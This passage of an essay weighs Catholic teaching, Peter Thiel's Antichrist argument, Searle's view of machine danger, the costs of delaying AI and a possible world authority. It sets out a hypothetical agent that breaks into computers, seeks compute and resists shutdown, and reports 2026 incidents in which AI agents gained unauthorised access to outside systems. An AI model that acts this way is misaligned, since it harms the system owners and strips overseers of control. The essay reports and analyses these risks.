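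His sources also support him less than he suggests. In Paul's letter, the people who say "peace and safety" are about to be surprised by disaster, and the passage does not mention the Antichrist. Its warning could equally apply to a company that tells the public its models are safe. In Vladimir Solovyov's 1900 story of the Antichrist, one of Thiel's main sources, the Antichrist's chief assistant is a magician who has mastered the latest Western science. Thiel and Wolfe themselves say that the Antichrist they detect in Bacon's *New Atlantis* also gains power through invention. A tyrant might own the best technology rather than suppress it, and Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist would be glad to have Palantir.

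### How theologians have replied

Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan who signed both the 2025 Rome appeal and the call to prohibit superintelligence, answered Thiel in an essay called "American Heresy". The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Thiel, publicised the essay in *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome*. Thiel later complained that a priest who had not attended his talks had publicly wondered whether Thiel should burn at the stake for a "heresy against the liberal consensus". He did not name the priest but almost certainly meant Benanti. If that phrase describes the essay fairly, Benanti was objecting mainly to Thiel's politics. Benanti also belongs to the group Thiel accuses, because he supported international enforcement in the Rome appeal.

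In *Peter Thiel in Rome* (Spadaro, 2026), the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro, whom Francis appointed to a senior post in the Vatican's culture department, writes about Thiel, an investor who had come to the city as an interpreter of the Apocalypse. Spadaro mainly objects that Thiel's interpretation turns the Gospel into a tool for analysing geopolitics and any attempt to regulate AI or slow it down into "a preparation for the reign of the Antichrist", a phrase that Yuin Labs' *Termites* attributes to Spadaro. Lichtenberg similarly complains that nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith with people who believe its supporters serve the Antichrist. He also points out that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Thiel's self-interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't prove him wrong.

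Other theologians dispute what should hold the Antichrist back. Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians mentions a restrainer (*katechon* in Greek), which the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party, identified with Christian empire. According to Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon*, the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago. Palaver now rejects the conclusion that Christians need a political power to protect them. His *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025) traces the restrainer to archaic, pre-Christian religion. Palaver adds that René Girard, the philosopher who taught Thiel at Stanford, thought sincere Christian faith and practice restrained evil well enough, and that Girard feared a new union of church and state. If Palaver is right, Christians have no religious reason to want a powerful state to build AI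 first.

In July 2026, Thiel and Wolfe turned to Benedict XVI for support in First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist*. They claim that he believed he was living in the end times, and they quote a 2015 letter in which he wrote that the power of the Antichrist was expanding. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts their evidence of his lasting interest in the subject, while Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) objects that Thiel misunderstands him. Even if Thiel and Wolfe are right about Benedict's beliefs, their essay adds little to the case against slowing AI. Lichtenberg describes it as a portrait of a technology regulator, but it does not discuss AI regulation and mentions AI only among the dangers that young people fear.

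Thiel and Wolfe think the figure Benedict had in mind was Hans Küng, a Swiss theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace. By that reasoning, the interfaith signing at Hiroshima should alarm Christians too. But Thiel and Wolfe leave out that Benedict called for a world political authority in *Caritas in Veritate*, which is more worldwide government than Küng's project required.

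Thiel has Christian defenders, some of them cautious. In *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (2026), a writer for The Washington Stand refused to join the protesters in Rome but conceded that Thiel was wrong about some things. Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel, asks readers of *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* to consider his record, citing his early bets on Facebook and Donald Trump. Those bets show that Thiel sometimes notices things before others do, but they are poor evidence that he reads the Book of Revelation correctly.

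### Leaving AI to worse hands

At the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado on 30 June 2026, five weeks after the Vatican published *Magnifica Humanitas*, Thiel accused Pope Leo of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation (Walters, 2026, *Peter Thiel in Aspen*). The audience laughed, according to IBTimes UK's *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV*, but Thiel was making a serious argument that the encyclical slows only one side if Americans listen to the pope and the Chinese government does not. Bär's *Pope Leo XIV, Peter Thiel, and the Future of Humanity* summarises the broader complaint as a fear that democracies are placing unnecessary constraints on themselves while authoritarian states place none.

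JD Vance, the Catholic vice president, had raised the same worry more tentatively a year before the encyclical. He was in Rome for Leo's inaugural Mass in May 2025 when Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He also said he looked to the Church for moral leadership on AI that the American government was not equipped to give.

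Christians have used this reasoning before. The Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued against pacifists in 1940 that people who refuse to use power may leave it to tyrants. John Paul II told the UN in 1982 that nuclear deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable", though only as a step towards progressive disarmament. His statement is probably the best Catholic precedent for staying in the AI race, but a government that relied on it would also have to be working seriously for an agreement to end the race.

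Thiel is probably right that the pope has more influence in America than in China. About a fifth of American adults are Catholic, compared with less than one per cent of China's population, and the Holy See has diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of Beijing. But Leo addressed everyone and asked for international institutions, not just American restraint, and Trump has refused to slow down anyway. The argument also assumes that whoever builds the technology will control it. The risk of a dictatorship having an obedient system would be a good reason not to fall behind, but a system that nobody could control would be dangerous whichever country built it.

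Some conservatives who worry about China do not treat Leo as an obstacle. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* presents the encyclical as an alternative to the Chinese Communist Party's way of governing technology, and quotes Leo's statement that the state should not subsume the individual or the family. The column also supports giving AI developers a legal duty of care towards children, so a person can want America to lead and still accept limits on how its companies behave.

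### What the arguments would rule out

The table applies each argument to increasingly broad forms of restraint.

| Argument | One company delays its own model | One country slows training by law | Rival countries slow down together | A world body enforces a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention shares in God's work | No objection if the delay improves the work | No objection if the law serves a good purpose | The same | The same |
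| Charity towards those whom AI could help | Opposed, unless the delay prevents greater harm | The same | The same | The same |
| Thiel's Antichrist argument | No objection in principle | Little objection in principle | Suspicious, as a step towards world control | Opposed |
| Worse hands would gain | Opposed if a dangerous rival would catch up | Opposed | No objection if each can check the others | No objection if it binds the rivals too |
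| Andreessen's secular objection | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |

Of these objections, only Andreessen's applies to every kind of slowdown. Thiel's argument about the Antichrist gives no reason to oppose a laboratory that spends six more weeks on testing, or a diocese that keeps chatbots out of its schools, since neither brings a world government closer. But National Catholic Reporter describes his Antichrist as either a one-world government or Luddites who want to stop or slow technology, and the second description would include many people who have never asked for a world government. He also expects a slowdown by America alone to help Beijing and a slowdown by everyone to help the Antichrist, so there is almost no restraint he could approve. His published essays do not consider the obvious alternative, a verified agreement between a few rival states with no world government above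 them.

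## Whether a machine that does not understand can endanger humanity

Rival states would have to give up a great deal to slow AI by agreement, and the case for doing so is strongest if AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. Some people rule out such a catastrophe because they think a machine has no mind. The Catholic Church can seem to agree with them. In paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that AI imitates some functions of intelligence but has no experience, conscience or real understanding. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), from two Vatican departments, had already given the reasons for this view.

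### What the Church means by intelligence

Computer scientists have often defined intelligence by results. John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop that launched AI research, wanted machines to behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The Vatican's departments object that this definition ignores how a system produces its answers. They hold that intelligence belongs to the whole person and, following Thomas Aquinas, that it works through both reason, which proceeds step by step, and intellect, which grasps a truth inwardly. Someone checking a proof uses reason to get from one line to the next and intellect to see that the next line follows.

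The departments also think human intelligence depends on having a body. People learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset in a way that no device working only with data can. They also learn with and through one another, and they want to know why things are as they are, even when the answer is of no use to them. The departments believe this desire leads finally to God. On this account, an AI model doesn't know what grief is, even though it can describe grief well because it has trained on the words of many people who grieved.

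The departments conclude that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think. They mostly present this as true in principle, although they write at one point that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves a slight possibility that a future system could. Their main purpose is to protect people. If intelligence were only the ability to perform tasks, a person's worth might seem to depend on performance, and they mention the unborn, the unconscious and the suffering old as people who would then be valued less. They hold that human dignity comes from being created in God's image, so a machine that outperformed everyone at everything would not reduce that dignity or acquire it. These arguments do not cover whether the machine is safe.

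### From no understanding to no danger

Some readers come close to treating the problem with AI as entirely human. A columnist for SunStar, a Philippine newspaper, summed up *Magnifica Humanitas* as teaching that the problem is "not technological but human", and that what matters is the kind of people we become, not what the machines can do. If that were the whole truth, there would be little reason to worry about a machine escaping control.

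The American philosopher John Searle argued for the full conclusion without appealing to religion. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another. People outside pass in questions and get back good answers, yet the man understands neither. Searle inferred that a computer, which also only follows rules for symbols, understands nothing either. In 2014 he applied this argument to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines cleverer than people. He wrote that computers rising up to kill us are "not a real danger" because they have no motivation, autonomy or agency. Hibbard (2014) quotes this passage in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine summarizes the argument as saying that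 computers have no will, so they threaten us only if people misuse them, as people can misuse fire.

Searle anticipated an obvious reply by agreeing that a computer without consciousness could fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess. But he wrote that a malicious superintelligence would need real malice, which requires consciousness. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, writing on the blog of Oxford University Press, rejects the Chinese room argument, but he also maintains that Searle's conclusion about a robot uprising fails even for those who accept that argument. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from MIRI, a Californian institute that studies catastrophic risks from AI, criticises Searle's review for scarcely addressing Bostrom's ideas. Bostrom's argument does not require the machine to be malicious.

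Searle's own example of chess shows the flaw in his argument. A chess program has no wish to win, yet it reaches that goal against a grandmaster who is doing everything possible to prevent it.

The same thing could happen outside chess. Suppose a developer trains an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, and scores it on how many tasks it finishes, but the score leaves out something people care about, such as staying out of other people's computers. If breaking in helps the agent finish tasks, training will tend to favour breaking in. Extra computing power and not being switched off help with almost any task, so a sufficiently capable agent might pursue both although nobody asked it to. People who tried to stop it would then be obstacles, much as the grandmaster's rook is. Whether real systems will become that capable is an open question, but each of these steps depends on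 what the system does and how well it does it, not on whether it feels anything.

A better version of the argument is that a machine without understanding would be too incompetent to do much harm, since a plan to overpower humanity would meet endless surprises it could not handle. The Vatican's departments write of AI's "inherent limitations". Unlike the claim about malice, this one is about ability, so tests can provide evidence against it. The argument is also less reassuring than it seems. A system with great technical skill could do a lot of damage because it did not understand what any child knows about other people.

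The Holy See wants autonomous weapons banned mainly because machines lack moral judgement, so it does not treat a lack of conscience as a lack of danger. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* denies that AI can think, but it also takes existential risk seriously and warns that people's control over models "may effectively diminish" as the models learn more independently. MIRI's reply also addressed a post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had called AI "a tool, not a threat". *Antiqua et Nova* calls it "a tool, not a person", which is a different claim, because a Catholic can believe that a machine understands nothing and also that it might kill a great many people. Paragraph 99 is therefore no reason to reject a slowdown.

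### Who answers for the machine

The Catholic account does affect who is to blame. The departments write that only human beings are moral agents, and that someone must be accountable at each stage of a decision made with AI. A company could not excuse itself by saying its model chose to do harm. Users share the responsibility because they decided to give the AI that power.

A law in the Book of Exodus fits the case fairly well. The owner of an ox that gores someone to death is liable only if the ox was in the habit of goring and the owner had been warned but did not keep it in. The ox is dangerous even though it has no conscience and its owner did not tell it to attack.

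The comparison with an ox also helps with a weak point in *Antiqua et Nova*. The document says that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them. That is true of a chess program, but less clearly true of a large model, whose developers reward certain results and hope that suitable aims develop. Such a model may pursue a goal that nobody assigned. Its developers would still be responsible, as the owner of the ox is, but a regulator who took *Antiqua et Nova* literally might look for a bad instruction when there was none.

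The refusal of AI rights follows partly from the same concern. The departments write that people should always avoid misrepresenting AI as a person, and in October 2026 Leo applied this to the law by opposing rights or legal personality for machines. His better argument is his worry that developers will hide behind their machines. A lack of inner experience would not be enough to justify his position, since the law already treats companies, which feel nothing, as persons for many purposes. Refusing rights would also help in an emergency, because nobody would have to consider a system's right to continue before switching it off.

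At the encyclical's launch, Olah (2026) said in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* that his team, which studies what happens inside AI models, had found evidence of introspection and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". In *RTMH*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, the blogger thezvi cites Olah to support the view that Leo is wrong to deny that AIs can think or be minds. But Olah said he did not know what the findings meant and asked for "ongoing discernment". A state that works like fear may involve no feeling, so his findings are compatible with paragraph 99.

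Safety depends on how a model's internal states affect its behavior. A state that functions like fear could lead a model to avoid being shut down, whether or not the model feels afraid. If research persuaded people that models suffer, this would be a new reason to slow down, since developers might be creating suffering on a huge scale. It would also make it harder to decide to switch off a dangerous system.

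### Too little about superintelligence, or too much

Critics of the encyclical who worry about losing control of AI mostly object to what Leo left out. According to Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), he does not discuss artificial general intelligence or acknowledge the catastrophic risks that leading scientists see in it. The article adds that the text sometimes reads like a 2022 paper on AI ethics, concerned with biased algorithms, water use and data, and that the Vatican did better in *Antiqua et Nova*. thezvi traces the omission to paragraph 99, arguing that Leo can deal only with "relatively mundane" dangers because he does not understand what AI could become.

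The departments denied that AI can think but still discussed existential risk, so the denial cannot be the whole explanation. The criticism still has merit, because someone who regards AI as a mere imitation may not ask how capable the imitation could become. Transformer's best example is Leo's recommendation of retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, which suits a limited loss of jobs. If AI could do nearly everything, as the companies hope, there might be little left to retrain for. Underrating AI's abilities can therefore weaken the Church's teaching on work, its oldest social concern, as well as on extinction.

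*Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* (ChinaTalk, 2026), by a Catholic analyst, defends the encyclical as "neither weak tea nor jihad". In this reading, Leo's most important move is to judge technology by whether it promotes human dignity rather than by its productivity. The Church sees work as part of how people mature, so it would not be satisfied with a world where machines did everything and everyone lived on a state income. This is a serious objection to the companies' plans, and it would apply even if their systems were perfectly obedient.

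Other critics think people talk about superintelligence too much. When the Future of Life Institute published its 2023 letter calling for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that it drew attention to imaginary future minds and away from harms that companies were already causing, including exploitation of workers and concentration of power. They had earlier called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together without regard to meaning. Their account of the technology is close to the Church's, although they reached it without theology. The Vatican's departments make a milder version of these critics' complaint by ranking misuse above existential risk.

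In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether worry about AI catastrophes crowds out worry about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Among more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, those who read headlines about catastrophes became more worried about them but no less worried about immediate harms. However, the experiments measured public opinion, and a legislature or research fund with limited time and money might still neglect one problem for the other.

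Some people reply to both groups of critics that the two dangers have a common cause, the race that Leo condemns. Olah told his audience at the Vatican that every leading laboratory, including his own, is under pressure to make money, stay at the frontier of research and satisfy geopolitical demands, as well as the older pressures of pride and ambition. The pressure that leads a company to shorten safety testing also gives it reason to sell to armies, and to automate jobs before anyone has worked out how the displaced workers will live.

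The ChinaTalk analyst also suggests that if labour becomes useless, people have much less leverage over those in power. Workers whom no employer needs cannot threaten to strike, so they would find it harder to correct a mistake made by a government, a company or a machine.

The race to develop AI raises the risk of both accidents and concentrated power, but a remedy for one can worsen the other. A government could end the race by putting all frontier development in one secure laboratory under its control. That might reduce the risk of an accident, but it would concentrate power more than any company has. Publishing every model openly would spread power, though a dangerous model could not then be recalled. Leo proposes slowing the race through international institutions that outsiders can inspect. If this worked, it would help with both dangers, which gives people worried about either one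 a reason to prefer it.

### What the incidents of 2026 showed

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It said it planned to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, review the incidents independently.

These incidents count heavily against the view that a machine is dangerous only when someone misuses it. Nobody told the agents to attack outside companies, and the break-ins were a problem for those companies whether or not the agents understood what they were doing. One could call it misuse to run such agents without secure enough barriers. But if misuse includes every failure of containment, the claim that AI is dangerous only through misuse is no longer reassuring. The incidents fit the Church's view of blame better than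 Searle's view of danger. The agents did something unauthorised, the companies that ran them are responsible for it, and after July no developer can claim, like the owner of the ox, that there had been no warning.

The incidents also show that skilled developers failed to contain their own systems during tests, when one would expect people to be watching closely. That is a good reason to doubt that they could contain much stronger ones.

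The incidents are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. People discovered them, and the companies investigated and reported them. To endanger humanity, a system would have to escape notice or resist correction for a long time, and gain some means of killing on a vast scale. Breaking into a company's computers is a small part of that. Test conditions may also have encouraged the behaviour, since an agent asked to show how well it can hack is already being directed to break into something. Exceeding the limits of such a test is a different failure from starting an attack during an unrelated task, such as booking flights. The incidents show that loss of control is already a problem, but the probability that it would end in extinction remains a matter of judgement.

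### Evidence that could change minds

People who fear loss of control would have reason to worry less if more capable agents, given the same access to outside systems, overstepped their limits less often each year. They would have even more reason if researchers could look inside a model and reliably predict what it would do in untested situations. A few months without incidents would be weak evidence, because developers might have given their agents less access.

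Those who regard superintelligence as a distraction should reconsider if AI agents begin to break into systems during ordinary work, hide what they have done, or keep resisting shutdown after developers have tried to fix the problem. These critics could strengthen their case by showing that laws against catastrophic risk have replaced protections for workers, or that companies have used talk of extinction to escape liability for harm they are already causing.

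Evidence is less likely to change the teaching in paragraph 99. The Church would say that a model that passed every test of moral reasoning had imitated one more function of intelligence. Even if Olah's team found much more detailed likenesses to human emotion, a Catholic could still deny that the model felt anything. Bishops can decide whether to support a slowdown without settling this question, because their decision depends on what the systems do and whether people can stop them.

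## Who would bear the cost of delay, and who could enforce it

A bishop who decides that AI is dangerous enough to slow down still faces two practical objections. People may die whom faster development would have saved, many of them in poor countries, and nobody can impose a delay on every developer. The objections are linked, because an authority able to delay AI would also help decide who goes without it.

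### Whether delay harms the poor

Catholic teaching contains good arguments against delay. The universal destination of goods now covers technology and data as well as the earth's goods. Christians also have a duty to heal. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus tells his followers that whatever they did for the sick they did for him. The Church today runs some 5,000 hospitals. If AI could diagnose tuberculosis in a village without a doctor, a Catholic who holds it back has to justify the delay to the people who live there.

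In paragraphs 108 and 109 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that AI tends to increase the power of those who are already powerful. If he is right, faster development may give the technology's owners more control over a village's schools, clinics and markets, and it won't necessarily bring the village the benefits of AI sooner.

Recent evidence supports both points. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI tool checking their decisions made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result, and patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they said they felt better. But fewer errors are a real gain where doctors are scarce.

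In another Kenyan experiment, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and found no average effect on their performance. Owners who had been doing well did about 15 per cent better with the adviser, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse, so the tool widened the gap between them. Similar gaps exist between countries. Microsoft estimated that about 25 per cent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in late 2025, against 14 per cent in poorer ones, and that the difference was growing. Economists at the International Monetary Fund calculated the same year that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

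How much a slowdown would hurt the poor depends on what slows down. The Nairobi clinics used a model that already existed, so a halt to frontier training would not have taken it away, but slower adoption, which Leo supports in paragraph 106, could have kept them from using it. His most explicit request about pace is therefore more likely than a training halt to deprive poor patients of help this year, unless those who follow it distinguish between a clinic without doctors and a school that wants to save money on teachers.

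Slower training would hurt poor people mainly by delaying the benefits of future models, such as new drugs. How much this would hurt them depends on whether the drugs would have reached them. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996 at more than $10,000 a year. Most Africans who needed it went without for years, until the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for about $350 in 2001 and donors began to pay. People died because of the price of a treatment that already existed. Benedict XVI had this sort of case in mind in section 22 of *Caritas in Veritate*, where he criticised rich countries for guarding intellectual property too zealously, especially in health care. The example weakens the claim that haste helps the poor, but it doesn't refute it, because a drug has to be discovered before it can reach anyone.

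### Precaution against delay

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the precautionary principle, taken strictly, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk of grave harm. Golden Rice is an example. Scientists announced in 2000 that they had modified rice to supply vitamin A, a deficiency of which blinds and kills children. The Philippines approved it for farmers only in 2021, and a court there revoked the approval in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had already lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life because of the delay. Opponents of the crop may not deserve all the blame, since Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming, found that breeders had trouble producing varieties that yielded well. Still, a regulator who considers only the risks of the rice will overlook the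 harm to children who go without it.

The Catholic version of the principle partly avoids this problem, because the *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* tells authorities to count the risks of not intervening as well. Francis's stricter rule, which makes promoters prove a suspect project safe, is harder to apply evenly. A government that holds back a medical technology also risks irreversible harm, because children could die before the cure arrives. Neither the developers nor the government could prove that their choice was safe.

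After a needless delay, though, survivors can lift the restrictions and develop the cure, even if it comes too late for some patients. Extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake. This is a good reason to worry more about extinction than about an equal number of deaths from disease, but it doesn't show how much delay would be worthwhile.

### A worked sum

The answer depends on how many deaths AI would avert and how much a delay would reduce the risk. Nobody knows either figure, so the numbers in the arithmetic below are illustrative.

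Suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive and that a delay means forgoing one million averted deaths. Suppose also that it reduces the chance of extinction. The expected number of lives it saves is the population multiplied by that reduction, so it breaks even when

8,200,000,000 × reduction in the chance of extinction = 1,000,000

The reduction needed is one million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.012 percentage points (one chance in 8,200). If the delay meant failing to avert ten million deaths, the reduction needed would be ten times larger, or about 0.12 percentage points.

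For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent, one chance in 8,200 is a small reduction, only about one part in 410 of the total. But someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 could never justify the delay by this calculation, since even removing the risk completely would save fewer lives than the delay would lose. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how large the danger is and whether delay reduces it. A delay that let a more careless developer take the lead could increase the danger, and the calculation would then count against it even if no patient were harmed by waiting.

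The calculation also counts only people alive now. Francis wrote in *Laudato Si’* that people owe justice to future generations, and counting them would make the reduction needed far smaller.

### Why Catholic ethics does not let the sum decide

In *Veritatis Splendor*, his 1993 encyclical on moral theology, John Paul II rejected the view that results alone make an act right or wrong. He argued that nobody can calculate all the good and bad effects of an action, and that some acts, such as deliberately killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever good they bring. By this reasoning, a company could not justify testing a dangerous system on people without their consent, however many future patients the system might help.

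Neither postponing a training run nor continuing one with reasonable care is that kind of act. Catholics have to judge both by their circumstances, including their foreseeable results, so the numbers matter. But they also have to consider what a person intends and has promised, and who bears the burdens.

The sum doesn't account for who bears the burdens. It would be the same whether the million people were all wealthy or all destitute. Under Catholic social teaching, people should give priority to the poor, who could lose whether or not AI development slows. They stand to lose most from a delay in medicine, and they have the least influence over companies that risk everyone's lives. A rich country that supports a slowdown for its own safety would owe them something in return.

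Existing medicine could make up for a good part of the lives lost to a delay in AI, at an affordable price. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, estimates that the best programmes against malaria and other diseases save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. At the higher figure, saving a million lives would cost $5.5 billion, though costs would probably rise well before charities had saved that many people. These estimates also weaken the argument of developers who say they must hurry for the sake of the sick, because people can save many of the sick now without a better model.

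### The call for a world authority

In 1963 John XXIII argued in *Pacem in Terris* that some problems had grown too large for separate states and needed a public authority with worldwide reach. Benedict took up the idea in section 67 of *Caritas in Veritate*, calling for an authority that all countries recognised, that law would regulate, and that had "effective power" to provide security and justice and make everyone comply with its decisions. Francis quoted him in section 175 of *Laudato Si’* and asked for stronger international institutions that could impose sanctions, with officials chosen fairly by agreement among governments. He thought they were necessary because finance operates across borders and tends to prevail over national politics. AI companies can also avoid a government's rules by moving a project to a country with looser ones, though neither Benedict nor Francis was writing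 about AI.

People who fear a world tyranny, as Peter Thiel does, might find a world authority alarming. Benedict shared the fear. In section 57 he warned against "a dangerous universal power of a tyrannical nature" and offered subsidiarity as the safeguard, with authority spread over several levels that work together. John XXIII had already required that nations create the authority by consent and that it not take over what individual states can do for themselves. In *Laudate Deum*, Francis added that people should not confuse cooperation between countries with power concentrated in one person or an elite.

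Applied to AI, these limits would leave most decisions to families, schools and national regulators. Only a few matters seem to need a world body, mainly checking that no country is secretly training a system beyond an agreed limit. Inspectors doing that work would have no reason to read anyone's messages or control what universities teach.

Subsidiarity only partly answers the fear of tyranny, because it covers who should hold a power but not how to remove someone who abuses it. Many of the governments that would choose the officials are dictatorships, whose consent is not their people's. An inspectorate might also find reasons to widen its mandate. If new methods let developers build dangerous systems with less computing power, inspectors would have to monitor many more computers.

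A right to leave an AI agreement would protect countries better, but the most dangerous developer could use it too. North Korea used the withdrawal clause of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Without a right to leave, someone would need the force to keep countries in the agreement. The popes call for an authority with both real power and the consent of all, but they do not explain in their texts what it should do when a powerful country withdraws its consent.

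### What nuclear arms control achieved

The popes developed their idea of a world authority partly in response to nuclear weapons, and the history of arms control gives some idea of what such an authority could achieve. In 1946 the United States proposed an international body that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, with no veto to protect a state that cheated. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, rejected controls while the United States kept its bombs. Governments later agreed to more modest measures. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites by agreement with each state, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

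President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Treaties are only part of the reason, since American protection also persuaded some allies not to build their own, but the record suggests that inspections and a shared rule can work without a world government. The big powers have restrained themselves much less. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Holy See was among the first to ratify the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

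AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons in some ways. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few places can make. The largest AI models need many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, both of which inspectors could look for, but once a model exists, anyone who obtains the file can copy it. Inspectors would also have to see how companies use their computers, which would reveal commercial secrets. Governments want to use AI every day in their offices and armies, which they never wanted to do with nuclear weapons. Under a limit on training, the leading countries would have to give up some of their lead, whereas most countries covered by the rule against nuclear weapons had none to give up.

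In *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Cusimano Love (2026) stresses that Leo wants citizens, developers, governments and international organisations involved, so that technology elites do not make the pivotal decisions alone. Public pressure helped bring about the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests after parents learned that fallout was reaching their children's milk, but AI has not yet produced a harm that families can understand so easily.

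The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries that gave up the bomb help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency still helps poorer members set up radiotherapy for cancer. An AI agreement could ease the burden of delay in a similar way, by limiting the most dangerous training and promising poor countries cheap access to existing medical and educational tools. That would be closer to the Catholic principle of the universal destination of goods than an unlimited race or a complete halt.

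### Whether the Vatican could mediate

Any such agreement would need the United States and China. In *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?*, Wiaterek argued that the Holy See might help, given its record of peacemaking, and set out three ways it could. After the encyclical appeared, the National Catholic Register asked several experts about the idea in *Can Pope Leo Help Stop the ‘AI Arms Race’?* Brian Green, the Santa Clara ethicist, said the Church might be the only institution able to lead the moral discussion. Unlike a government, the Holy See has no AI industry to protect. Possible forms of help included a world summit, talks between the two countries' AI companies, and quiet work by papal diplomats.

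Popes have successfully mediated between governments before. In 1885 Leo XIII settled a quarrel between Germany and Spain over the Caroline Islands. In December 1978 John Paul II stepped in when Argentina and Chile came close to war over islands in the Beagle Channel. Argentina's military rulers never accepted the terms he proposed, and the two countries signed a treaty only in 1984, after an elected government had replaced the junta. In 2014 Francis wrote to the presidents of the United States and Cuba, and the Vatican hosted their delegations as they agreed to restore relations. In each case the dispute was fairly narrow, and the settlement came when both governments wanted one. AI is a much larger matter, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has asked for a way out of the race.

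The National Catholic Register article also cites a claim by Will Jones, who leads the Future of Life Institute's work with religions, that the Vatican fostered cooperation against nuclear proliferation and human cloning. Cloning is a less helpful example than it sounds, because the Holy See wanted a treaty against all human cloning and governments could not agree on one. In 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a nonbinding declaration, which the United States voted for and China voted against.

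Leo recently offered the Vatican as neutral ground for talks between Russia and Ukraine, but later said that the Holy See lacked the leverage to bring them together. The church historian Massimo Faggioli, quoted in Religion Watch's *Vatican seeking new diplomatic role under Leo XIV*, doubts that states accept the Vatican as a real mediator between countries at war, although they use papal funerals and Masses as occasions to meet. His doubt applies less strongly to America and China, which are not at war.

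As an observer at the UN, the Holy See can speak and circulate proposals but cannot vote. It is a full member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, so it would have some relevant experience if governments created a similar body for AI. In a July 2026 message to a UN summit on AI in Geneva, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, assured participants of the Holy See's "presence and openness to dialogue", according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*. He was offering to take part and did not propose that the Holy See mediate.

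Beijing is the greater obstacle. It has no diplomatic relations with the Holy See, and the two have long disputed who may name China's Catholic bishops. Under a 2018 agreement, Francis accepted seven bishops the government had appointed, according to DC Journal's *Thinking Machines*. The two sides have renewed it since, most recently in 2024 for four years, so Beijing does deal with the Vatican when it sees an advantage. But Green told the Register that America was at least willing to listen to the pope and China was "absolutely not willing".

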